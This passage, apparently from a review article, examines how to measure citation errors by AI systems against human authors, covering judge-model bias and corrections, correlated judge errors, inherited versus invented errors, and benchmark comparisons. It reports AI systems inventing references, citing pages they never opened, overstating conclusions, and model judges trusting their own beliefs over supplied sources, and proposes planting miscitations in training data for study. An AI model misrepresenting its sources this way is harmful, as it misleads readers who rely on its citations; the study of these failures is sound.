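But a judge may well perform differently on chatbot and human text. A chatbot might write short sentences with one claim each, while human authors pack several claims and sources into one. The judge would then raise fewer false alarms on the chatbot's text. It might also miss more of the chatbot's errors if they are fluent overstatements rather than wrong numbers. The following invented figures illustrate the effect when the true error rate is 15% in both groups.

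| | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Observed error rate | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| Corrected with the judge's figures for human text | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected with the figures for each group | 15% | 15% |

The AI system wrongly appears 7 points better in the raw rates. Applying the correction for human text to both groups widens this false gap to 10 points. The two groups come out equal only when each has its own correction.

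This has happened with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a model to grade two other models' answers to biology questions with known answers. The better model was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. The judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and using the same correction for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead. The judge's J was only 0.09 for the better model's answers and 0.38 for the other's.

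Separate corrections removed the false result but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is useless. With a J near zero, small errors in estimating sensitivity and specificity have enormous effects. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all citations − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

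For example, suppose people find errors in 15% of a labelled sample of AI citations, while the judge flags 14% of that sample and 13% of all the citations. With λ = 1, the estimate is 14%. The method sets λ lower for a worse judge, so with a useless judge it uses only the human labels. In the biology test, the method put the better model ahead but overstated the gap, at about 15 points. The labelled sample has to come from the same group as the citations being measured, so this method also needs one labelled sample of human text and another of AI text.

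Researchers do not always collect both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge's sensitivity (0.87) and specificity (0.97) were both very good. But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which both comments were written by people, and the paper acknowledges that it could only assume the judge did equally well on those.

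### A judge that learned from the same literature

The correction removes a judge's average bias but does not show which citations the judge gets wrong. This matters when the judge and the tested model were trained on the same papers. If most articles cite the nap trial as evidence about older adults in general, a judge may approve that claim because it is familiar, although the trial found the effect only in people with hypertension. A system that repeats this common misreading would then score better than one that makes equally serious but rarer mistakes. Human specialists can share a misreading too, particularly if they grade a well-known paper from memory.

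There is good evidence that models accept each other's errors, although it comes from tasks other than labelling citations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to judge other models' answers to test questions. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. The effect was stronger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same provider.

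Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that a citation is sound.

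Using judges from different companies does not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that chatbots made many of the same mistakes as a different kind of judging model. Shared training data could be the reason, but so could overly literal reading or faulty human labels, and the paper could not distinguish between these explanations.

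Giving the judge the source text should help, because it can then compare the statement with the trial instead of relying on memory, but it may still rely on memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate by the reference. When they replaced the reference with a false answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy barely changed when the false reference matched a judge's existing beliefs, so the judges could do the task but relied on their own beliefs when the reference contradicted them. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

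Newer judges did much better. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning also helped. Qwen-3-30B dropped to 49.3% without it, while a version that reasons first dropped only to 85.2%. The test was also harsher than ordinary use, because many of the false references were absurd. With plausible ones, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%.

In this test, the judges most often failed by rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference. The equivalent for citations is flagging an accurate report of a surprising finding. The judges less often made the reverse mistake, which for citations would be approving a familiar misreading that the source contradicts. Evaluators should watch for both, since a judge that tends to reject surprising findings would penalise the system that reports its sources most accurately.

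Some precautions take little effort. The evaluator can require the judge to quote the sentences behind each verdict and have a program check that they appear in the source. He et al. ran this kind of check on the passages their model selected and found that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences had no match. The evaluator can also use the swapped-reference test. If the judge still approves a citation after someone has edited the source to contradict it, the judge is not relying on the source.

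The labelled sample should also include well-known misreadings, such as citations of the opioid letter that leave out the hospital setting, so that the evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity to them separately. A judge might catch 80% of errors overall but only 40% of these. None of these studies has measured that difference for citations, so for now a low error rate from a model judge is least reliable for the most cited papers.

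## Separating errors learned from the literature from errors the model invents

Once judges have labelled a model's citations, the evaluator knows how many are wrong, but not why. For example, a model might cite a trial as showing that naps lower blood pressure in older adults, when the trial found this only in those with hypertension. The model may have inherited this error by repeating what appears in most papers, or invented it by dropping the restriction itself.

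Cleaner training text should reduce errors learned from the literature, but models would still invent others, because they make errors even when their training text contains none. Reducing invented errors requires retrieval, checking or abstention. To encourage abstention, Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident. A right answer then scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 9. If the model is 50% confident in a reference, giving it has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, so abstaining is better. This rule offers little protection against a misreading that 95% of the training passages share, since the model may be 95% confident in it.

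### What makes an error inherited

Strictly, an error is inherited if the model would not have made it had the training text been correct. Finding the same error in the training text does not establish this, because the model might have made it anyway. To establish it for a finished chatbot, the developer would have to retrain the model on corrected text.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, provides the closest existing classification. An error is Type A if the correct fact was in the training data, Type B if an incorrect or misleading version was there, and Type C if neither was. One error can be both A and B, as the popular misreading of the nap trial would be if the training data also contained the trial's own report. The types therefore describe what was in the training data and don't establish what caused the error.

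Four tests can help an evaluator judge whether a model learned an error from the literature or invented it. Researchers have run versions of three of them, but mostly on material other than citations.

| Test | What the evaluator compares | Closest study so far |
|---|---|---|
| Known misprints | The model's wrong details with misprints already in print | A nonsense phrase |
| Matched papers | Errors on widely misread papers with errors on similar papers | None; a proposal |
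| Supplied source | Errors with and without the source in front of the model | Descriptions of people |
| Training text | The model's errors with the text it learned from | Software packages; planted errors in mathematics |

### Matching errors to known misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to detect copying by human authors, and the same idea works for a model. The evaluator asks many times for a reference that has a popular misprint, with web search switched off, and counts how many of the wrong answers match the misprint. Let *m* be the share that match, *c* the chance that an invented error would match, and *h* the share of errors that the model inherited from this misprint. Then

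*m* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*, so *h* = (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

If 30% of the wrong answers match and *c* is 2% (both invented figures), then *h* is 0.28/0.98, or about 29%.

The test works only with misprints that are both common and hard to make by accident. If two thirds of the 45 known misprints in citations of the 1973 physics paper are simple slips, they account for about 30 of the 50 or so likely slips in a reference. A model making such slips at random would match a known misprint more than half the time.

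Even the most common misprint of that paper, page 118 instead of 1181, is a poor test item. Many models process long numbers in groups of up to three digits, so they write 1181 as "118" followed by "1". A model that stops one step early produces the misprint even if it has never seen it. To estimate *c*, the evaluator can check how often the model drops the last digit of page numbers that have no such misprint in the literature.

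Two of the other papers that Simkin and Roychowdhury examined look more promising. Authors had misprinted 61 of 397 citations (15%) of a 1989 article by Bak and Tang, and 263 of 2,578 (10%) of a 1974 article by Wilson. The correct details are still far more common, so a chatbot that favours the most likely continuation will rarely reveal what it has learned about the misprints. The evaluator therefore needs many samples or, better, the model's probabilities.

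The researchers who studied "vegetative electron microscopy" had such probabilities for GPT-3.5. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that the model's 17 most likely completions of a passage all gave the nonsense phrase. One of the researchers told Freethink (*AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*) that they could also roughly date the phrase's entry into the training data, because older models did not produce it. An evaluator could compare older and newer models on a reference in the same way. A model whose training data ends before a misprint first appeared cannot have inherited it, so the model's rate of making the same mistake is another estimate of *c*.

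A model is even less likely to match a whole non-existent reference from the literature by chance. It would not independently invent the author names, title and year in the Van der Geer reference, but it could have learned them from Elsevier's guide for authors or from Harzing's articles exposing the mistake. Reciting the reference therefore shows only that it was in the training data. Citing it for an unrelated claim, as published papers do, is better evidence that the model learned the error from the literature.

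Similar errors are much weaker evidence of a shared source than identical ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models typically kept the correct first author and invented the remaining ones. Two models can both do this without having been trained on the same faulty reference.

### Comparing misread papers with matched ones

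The misprint test covers only bibliographic errors. To test for quotation errors, an evaluator could collect papers that many authors misread, such as the opioid letter by Porter and Jick and the commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, and match each one with a paper of similar age, field and citation count that authors usually report correctly. The model would write about both from memory, and judges who do not know which group a paper belongs to would grade the citations.

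The evaluator also needs to know how often the model would make the same kind of mistake without a precedent. So for each matched paper, the evaluator writes down in advance a misreading similar to the one found in citations of its partner, such as omitting that the patients were in hospital. The figures below are invented and assume 200 citations in each group.

| | Misread papers | Matched papers |
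|---|---|---|
| All errors | 80 (40%) | 30 (15%) |
| The misreading in question | 56 (28%) | 8 (4%) |
| Other errors | 24 (12%) | 22 (11%) |

On the misread papers, 70% of the errors (56 of 80) repeat the literature's own misreading. The model probably did not learn all of these from the literature, since it makes the equivalent mistake in 4% of its citations of the matched papers. Subtracting that 4% from the 28% of citations that repeat the misreading leaves 24 percentage points, or 60% of the errors on misread papers. The rates of other errors are nearly equal in the two groups, as they should be if the papers are well matched.

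Inherited errors could still be a small share of all the model's errors. If 5% of its citations go to widely misread papers, its total error rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 15% = 16.25%. Inherited errors account for 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 percentage points of that, or about 7% of all errors. This share is a minimum, because the errors on matched papers may include rarer misreadings that the model learned from its training text. The share would be larger for a model that cites famous papers more often.

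If the citations were independent, the margin of error on the 24 points would be about 7 points either way. But ten answers about the opioid letter are not independent of each other, so the evaluator needs many papers rather than many answers about a few.

The papers being compared need similar citation counts because models remember famous papers better. In Niimi's test of GPT-4.1, doubling a paper's citations was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the similarity between the generated and real references, where 1 is a perfect match. Matching citation counts to within a factor of two should therefore be close enough for testing bibliographic details, but it is unknown whether it is close enough for testing claims.

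A more serious problem is that some papers are easy to misread. A model that has learned little more than the title of the Newcastle–Ottawa commentary, for example, could make the same wrong guess as human authors did. Misreadings with an arbitrary element, such as mistakenly citing a 1978 chapter for the inverse efficiency score, are safer test items because a model is unlikely to produce them independently.

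The corrections of famous misreadings are also well known. Journalists and researchers have written a great deal about the opioid letter, so a model has had many chances to learn what the letter actually reported. A test that uses only such cases would probably underestimate how often models inherit misreadings that nobody has publicised.

### Giving the model the source

Another test is to give the model the full text of the misread paper and ask again. If the misreading disappears, the model was relying on memory the first time. If it persists, the cause could be a strong memory of the error or a new mistake in reading the text.

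Models often introduce new errors. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. A model that has just read the nap trial may therefore drop the restriction to people with hypertension even if no earlier author did.

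An evaluator could use a disguised copy of the paper to tell whether the model learned an error from the literature or invented it. The evaluator changes the names, title and treatment so that the model does not recognise the study, but keeps the structure and the restriction. The table shows how to interpret the results when the model misrepresents the original paper from memory.

| With the real text | With the disguised text | Likely explanation |
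|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Disappears | The model relied on memory, and the source corrects it |
| Persists | Disappears | Memory overrides the source |
| Persists | Persists | The model also makes the mistake when it reads the text |

Even the first two results do not prove that the model learned the misreading from the literature, since it may have generated the error from incomplete recall. The comparison with matched papers helps rule that out.

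Nobody seems to have run this test on misread papers, but Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used a similar control. They wrote short texts about people who shared names with 995 public figures, made copies with less familiar names, and gave both versions to three models. The models had to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. When the text contradicted what was true of the celebrity, none of the models gave the remembered answer. When the text left the information out, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for a made-up one.

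An evaluator should therefore supply the whole paper, not just the abstract. If the abstract does not say who took part in the nap trial, the model may fill the gap from memory, and the test would wrongly count that as memory overriding the text. The instructions also matter, since promising a bonus for specific answers increased the use of memory by 12.4 points in Wang and Song's experiment.

Their result for contradictions may be too optimistic when applied to citations. A text about a plumber who shares an actor's name is consistent with what the model learned about the actor, because two people can have the same name. There is no such way to reconcile a paper's text with a conflicting description of the same paper that the model learned in training. When GPT-4o acted as a judge, it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference answer it was supposed to use.

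The evaluator should also ask the two questions in separate conversations, so that the model's first answer doesn't influence its second. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tests models with a contradicting document shown either before or after they answer, and treats these as different situations. In one comparison where the document came after the answer, it still overrode 84.6% of answers about obscure facts. Widely misread papers are seldom obscure, so answers about them may be harder to correct.

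### Searching the training text

If the developer has published the training text, an evaluator can look for the error there. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

OLMoTrace is fast because it uses an index called infini-gram, which takes the strings starting at every position in the training text and sorts them alphabetically. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the index, so the software can count them by finding the first and last. For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training text. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones, keeps the longest and most unusual of the rest, and shows up to ten documents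 for each.

For citations, searching infini-gram directly is often better than using OLMoTrace, which does not allow a match to continue past a full stop and so would break "Varga, P. and Lindqvist, M. (2011)." into fragments. The ten documents are also too few to show how common an error is. With infini-gram, the evaluator can count how often the training text gives the nap trial's first page as 201 and how often as 291, and compare that ratio with the model's answers.

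An exact search is much less useful for misreadings, because authors word them in many ways. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem in computer code, where renaming the variables broke up the exact matches, and for passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. For a misreading, the evaluator could instead retrieve every passage that names Varga and Lindqvist and have judges label a sample.

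Finding a model's error in its training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as the cause of an answer. In *HALoGEN*, for example, Ravichander and colleagues collected the names of software packages that models had told users to import but that did not exist in the official index. They found 28 of OLMo's 73 invented packages (38%) in its training data, and 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 (72%) in a public collection of web pages. But the invented names included "my_class" and "your_project_directory", which would turn up in almost any large collection of code. The figures need a baseline, such as how often equally plausible names that the model did not produce appear in the same data.

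The causes also varied by subject. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the training data often contained the right one. When they described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The share for software packages therefore can't be used to estimate the share for citations. Ravichander and colleagues also asked models for references supporting false claims. About a third of the references GPT-4 gave did not exist, but the researchers did not trace these to training data.

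*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 non-existent references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI meeting. One of them, a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of another group's preprint, though the group later removed it. Ansari concludes that a chatbot probably learned the reference from that preprint, and calls this "contamination inheritance".

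The chatbot could have learned the reference from the preprint, but there are simpler explanations. The preprint's identifier dates it to December 2024, a year before the conference, so the chatbot would have needed very recent training data. Whoever wrote the later paper could have copied the reference by hand, or their chatbot could have found it through web search. Two chatbots could also have combined the same real papers in the same way. Ansari asks how many of the other references have such precedents, but the study does not answer this.

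Researchers cannot search the training data of most commercial models because the developers keep it secret. Public text collections are an imperfect substitute. If an error appears in one, the model may have seen it during training, but the error's absence is very weak evidence that the model invented it.

### Planting miscitations

The strongest test is to control the training data. A researcher could invent several hundred trials, write a report of each, and add passages in which fictitious authors cite them. The trials would be randomly split into two groups. In one, every passage would be accurate. In the other, a fixed share of the passages, say 20%, 50% or 80%, would misread the trial. After training, the model's error rate on the accurately cited trials measures invented errors, and any increase above that rate on the other trials measures inherited ones. Because the trials are assigned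 at random, citation counts and confusing reports cannot explain the difference.

The design can also handle misreadings that are easy to make. The researcher prepares two for each trial, such as extending the result to all adults and claiming that the trial found a lower risk of stroke, but plants only one. If a model invents its errors, planting a misreading should not make the model more likely to produce it.

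Methods for training such models already exist. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes adding an identifier to each training document and then teaching the model to cite the right one. This worked only when the model also trained on varied versions of the documents. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes training models to cite documents from their training data without searching for them. Researchers could adapt either method to study miscitation by adding false citing passages to the training documents.

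Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics are the closest thing to a planted-error study, and they suggest scoring the model against every error it could have made. If Krestnikov had compared the correct solution only with the wrong one in the training text, the correct solution's share of the probability would have been 77.6% instead of 59.0%. Comparing a correct page number with a single misprint would overstate a model's accuracy in the same way.

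The other precaution is to train a second model on text without errors. Krestnikov did this for one type of problem. The largest of the four models assigned 99.7% probability to the correct solution. The smallest, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned it only 64.1% and spread the rest over wrong solutions that were not in its training text. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed those errors to the training text.

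Planting errors in a model's training data would show how readily the model inherits an error that appears at a given frequency, but not how many of a commercial chatbot's errors are inherited, because that also depends on how often real authors repeat each misreading. The models would probably also be small, and the planted text might come late in training instead of being scattered among trillions of other tokens. But a researcher could run the experiment without any developer's cooperation.

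## Comparing AI systems with human authors

A reader choosing between a chatbot's answer and a human-written review wants to know which misrepresents its sources more often. Researchers have tested many AI systems and human authors, but have seldom given both the same task and the same judge. Error rates for AI systems alone range from under 1% to 95%, depending mostly on whether the system can search and which kind of error the test counts.

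### Scores for citing from memory

Xu and colleagues switched off search, asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science, and looked up the titles. The share of non-existent references ranged from 14.7% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 (released in August 2025) to 95.3% for Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025). It was 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and 42.5% for GPT-5 (August 2025).

The headline range of 14% to 95% also includes runs with search switched on. Search hardly changed the results for most models, and GPT-5 did worse with it (59.0%). But Xu and colleagues turned search on through a third-party service, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so these runs are poor evidence about retrieval.

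The test was also harsher than ordinary use. The instructions required a fixed number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model could not return fewer when it was unable to produce enough real ones. Averaged over all models, the share of non-existent references ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) found far fewer invented sources in a different field, Chinese law. They had seven systems write reports on 72 legal questions and scored the citations of laws and cases from 0 to 1 on *existence* (whether the cited source is real), *fidelity* (whether the report describes it accurately) and *applicability* (whether it supports the claim at hand). Three general-purpose models, writing without search, had average existence scores of 0.86 (GPT-5), 0.90 (Qwen3.6-Plus) and 0.92 (DeepSeek).

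Most systems mainly cited statutes, which many documents repeat, while many computer-science papers appear in few reference lists. A closed-book score therefore measures how well a model remembers one literature and may not carry over to another. The same three models scored about 0.95 for fidelity and 0.90 to 0.91 for applicability, so they lost about as many points for citing real sources that did not support the claim as for citing sources that did not exist.

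### Scores for citing with search

When AI systems work from documents, almost all the papers they cite can be real. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI system reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a sample of 100 reviews, checking software matched 1,346 of 1,356 citations to published papers, and at least one of the other ten referred to a real paper but gave the wrong venue. This task may have been easy, since a reviewer can take many references from the submission itself.

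Other tests found many more invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were made up. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* reports that 2.9% to 36.8% of references were hallucinated across six AI systems that write medical papers. List length also matters. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 made up ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry.

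Wrong details are more common than invented works. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with search in early 2026. Individual fields such as author, title and year were right 83.6% of the time, but only about half of the references had every field right.

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a similar result from August 2026. Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of references by GPT-5.5, 29.2% by Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabrications. If the three models wrote about the same number of references, about 11 of the 8,050 were invented. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number led to a different article. A wrong number is a bibliographic error and does not show whether the intended paper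 supports the claim, although Yesil Science presents these cases as real papers cited for claims they never made.

In the broadest test of support, published by Onweller and colleagues in May 2026, newer model versions did not always do better. Support fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for Opus 4.6 and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached 80% when the researchers limited it to two tool calls, so longer searches could explain its lower score better than poorer reading could.

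A report's conclusions can go too far even when each citation supports part of the report. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured this in seven systems in October 2026 (*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*). For each conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from all the cited documents and another collected evidence against it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially too strong. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research.

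The judge in that study was probably too strict. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more, although two human annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often.

| Systems (date of release or test) | Mode | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models (Xu and colleagues, released 2024–2025) | Closed-book | Non-existent references | 15–95% |
| GPT-5, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek (Li and colleagues, 2026) | Closed-book | Existence score, Chinese law | 0.86–0.92 |
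| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) | Search | References with any wrong field | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Yesil Science, August 2026) | Search | Problematic references, cardiology | 12%, 29%, 30% |
| 11 commercial models (Onweller and colleagues, May 2026) | Search | Citations that fail to support the statement | 23–61% |
| GPT Sol 5.6, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini Deep Research (Singha Roy and colleagues, October 2026) | Search | Conclusions too strong for the evidence | 27%, 52%, 93% |

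None of these tests scored human authors on the same task. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and GPT Luna 5.6 only 19%. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20% of citing authors read the original, but the 19% and 20% figures measure different things. GPT Luna had usually seen a search excerpt of a few hundred characters, while a person who copies a reference may have seen none of the paper or read all of it years earlier.

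### Direct comparisons with people

The best-known direct comparison involves OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million scientific papers before it answers. Its developers published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. They collected 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, and asked 16 scientists to compare them with AI answers to the same questions. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 51% of the time. The figure was 70% when OpenScholar's search methods ran with GPT-4o, a larger model, and 32% for GPT-4o alone.

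The university also states that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts, but its announcement gives no error rate for either. The preference figures can't substitute for error rates, because a scientist may prefer an answer for its detail or clarity without checking its citations. The result for GPT-4o alone fits the closed-book tests, since the same team found that GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its research citations.

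*DeepScholar-Bench* reports citation-support rates for both AI systems and human authors. Its developers took 63 conference papers from 2025 and had AI systems write each paper's related-work section from its abstract, using only arXiv as a source. They then measured the share of citations that supported at least one claim in the sentence citing them.

| Author of the section | Citations that support a claim |
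|---|---|
| The papers' human authors | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 with search | 70% |
| o3 with search | 43% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40% |
| The benchmark's own pipeline, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 94% |

The pipeline's four-point lead over people is weak evidence, because the AI systems and the human authors were judged differently. For the AI systems, a model compared each sentence with the exact excerpt the system had used. Nobody knows which passages the human authors had in mind, and a judge with only the titles and abstracts of their sources would have scored them too low, so the developers estimated the human rate by checking a small sample by hand. The difference in judging is less likely to fully explain the other systems' deficits of 20 to 50 points.

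The same benchmark also tested OpenScholar, running with the Llama 4 model, and only 1% of its citations supported a claim. Hardly any of the papers it retrieved were relevant, which suggests that its search did not work properly under the benchmark's restrictions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how OpenScholar cites when its search works.

In 2024 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, reported that articles on human genes written by its system PaperQA2 were more accurate than the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. This was an early sign that a system with search could be more accurate than a widely used human reference work. But volunteers write Wikipedia articles over many years, so the study did not compare PaperQA2 with experts doing the same task.

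*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" make up 12.7% of the citations in Wikipedia and 7.7% in Grokipedia. For "generally unreliable" sources, the shares are 2.9% and 5.4%. These figures depend on Wikipedia's own ratings. They measure which sources each encyclopedia cites, so Grokipedia could cite worse sources and still represent them accurately.

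### Why 17% is not the number to beat

Direct comparisons are scarce. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 23.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations failed, about six points more than the pooled human error rate of 16.9% for medicine. The two figures differ in almost every respect, so the gap does not show that the model cites less accurately than human authors.

| | Human rate of 16.9% | Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 23.2% | Likely effect |
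|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Authors chose what to claim, in their own field | The model answered questions that others had set | Favours people |
| Scope of a citation | Graders decide which statement the source is meant to back | It also covers earlier sentences without a citation | Favours people |
| Severity | Each team has its own rules for minor errors | Any contradicted, missing or uncertain fact fails | Probably favours people |
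| Judge | Researchers who read the source | A model, with 50 to 100 verdicts reviewed by people | Unknown |
| Text | Journals had reviewed and edited it | Unedited, but without the 10% of questions that produced no valid citations | Mostly favours people |

These differences could easily be larger than six points. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, the rule for partial support alone changed the rate by about 30 points. AI scores also change with the test. On an earlier benchmark, Claude with search had 94% supported citations and OpenAI Deep Research had 78%, well above most of the systems that Onweller and colleagues tested. The two tests differed in their questions and rules as well as their models.

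The table does not prove that Claude Opus 4.5 cites as well as people do. Most of the known differences make the model look worse than it would in an equal test, but nobody has measured their size, and the judge could have erred in either direction.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a research agent with cardiologists on whether napping lowers blood pressure in older adults. Both sides should answer the same question from the same databases, with the same limits on length and number of references and the same cut-off date. *DeepScholar-Bench*, for example, removed search results that appeared after the paper in question, so that a system could not find the finished text.

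The cardiologists have to work without chatbots, or the evaluator ends up comparing one AI system with another. This is now a concern because, in Xu and colleagues' survey, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question about AI use said they use AI tools in their research. The evaluator should also compare drafts at the same stage. If an editor checks the cardiologists' citations, an editor should check the agent's too.

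Judges should grade both sets blind, by the same rules and from the same amount of source text. The evaluator can avoid the problem in *DeepScholar-Bench* by asking the human authors to mark the passage they rely on as they write. If the judge is a model, the evaluator also has to measure the model's mistakes separately on human and AI text.

Error rates should be reported with a measure of how much each answer covers, since an author who cites almost nothing makes few mistakes. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the legal assistant Farui had the highest score for trustworthy citations, 0.91 out of 1, but it covered only 40% of what the reports were supposed to discuss. Its trust score was higher than its average applicability score, although each citation's trust score is the product of its existence, fidelity and applicability scores and cannot exceed any of them. This is presumably because a report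 that cites no laws or cases receives full marks for trust.

Several people should do the task, because a single author may be unusually careful or careless. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) had two people and three versions of ChatGPT write annotations independently. This design shows how much people differ from each other as well as from the models, although two people are too few to estimate the variation among people well.

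Closed-book scores have no natural human counterpart. Researchers normally look up a reference before they publish it, so comparing their published work with a model's memory is unfair. A fair comparison would require people to write references from memory, which is of little practical interest.

### Three human baselines

Even under equal conditions, the evaluator has to decide which human performance to use.

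| Baseline | What it can answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The published average | Would this system's citations make the literature more or less accurate? | The text has been through review and editing |
| An expert on the same task in the same time | Is the system a good substitute for the person who would otherwise do the work? | The result depends on the expert and the time limit |
| An author who checks every source | How many errors could careful work avoid? | It is slow and expensive to produce |

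The published average is the easiest baseline to obtain because the texts already exist. But the evaluator still has to draw a new sample of them and have the same judges grade both it and the AI text. The human-written sections in *DeepScholar-Bench* are a baseline of this kind.

For most decisions about whether to use a system, the best human baseline is an expert doing the same task. The OpenScholar comparison comes closest to this. Giving both the same amount of time can be unfair to the expert, because an agent may finish in ten minutes, which is too short for a person to read even one long paper. A sensible compromise is to give people a realistic time limit, such as a working day, and report how long each side took.

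The choice of human expert as the baseline can also reverse the result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists graded human and AI reviewers' criticisms of research papers. Criticisms from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were correct less often than those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but the models matched or beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure.

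The most demanding baseline is an author who checks every source, and none of these comparisons has used it. After writing, this author opens each source, finds the passage and corrects the sentence if necessary. The remaining errors would come mostly from difficult passages and disagreements about what counts as support. This baseline is right for text that nobody will check again, such as a clinical summary that goes straight to patients.

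### Existence and support need separate baselines

Human authors misrepresent their sources fairly often but seldom cite works that do not exist. Xu and colleagues found that 603 of about 2.2 million references (0.03%) in conference papers from 2020 to 2025 were untraceable. Chatbots probably wrote some of these, so the rate for people alone could be lower. But the search compared only titles, so it would have missed invented references that closely resemble real ones. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, it would be 0.3%.

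The pooled medical rate mostly leaves out untraceable sources, so it can't serve as a baseline for how often human authors cite sources that don't exist. The share of references that automated searches failed to match before 2023 can't serve as that baseline either.

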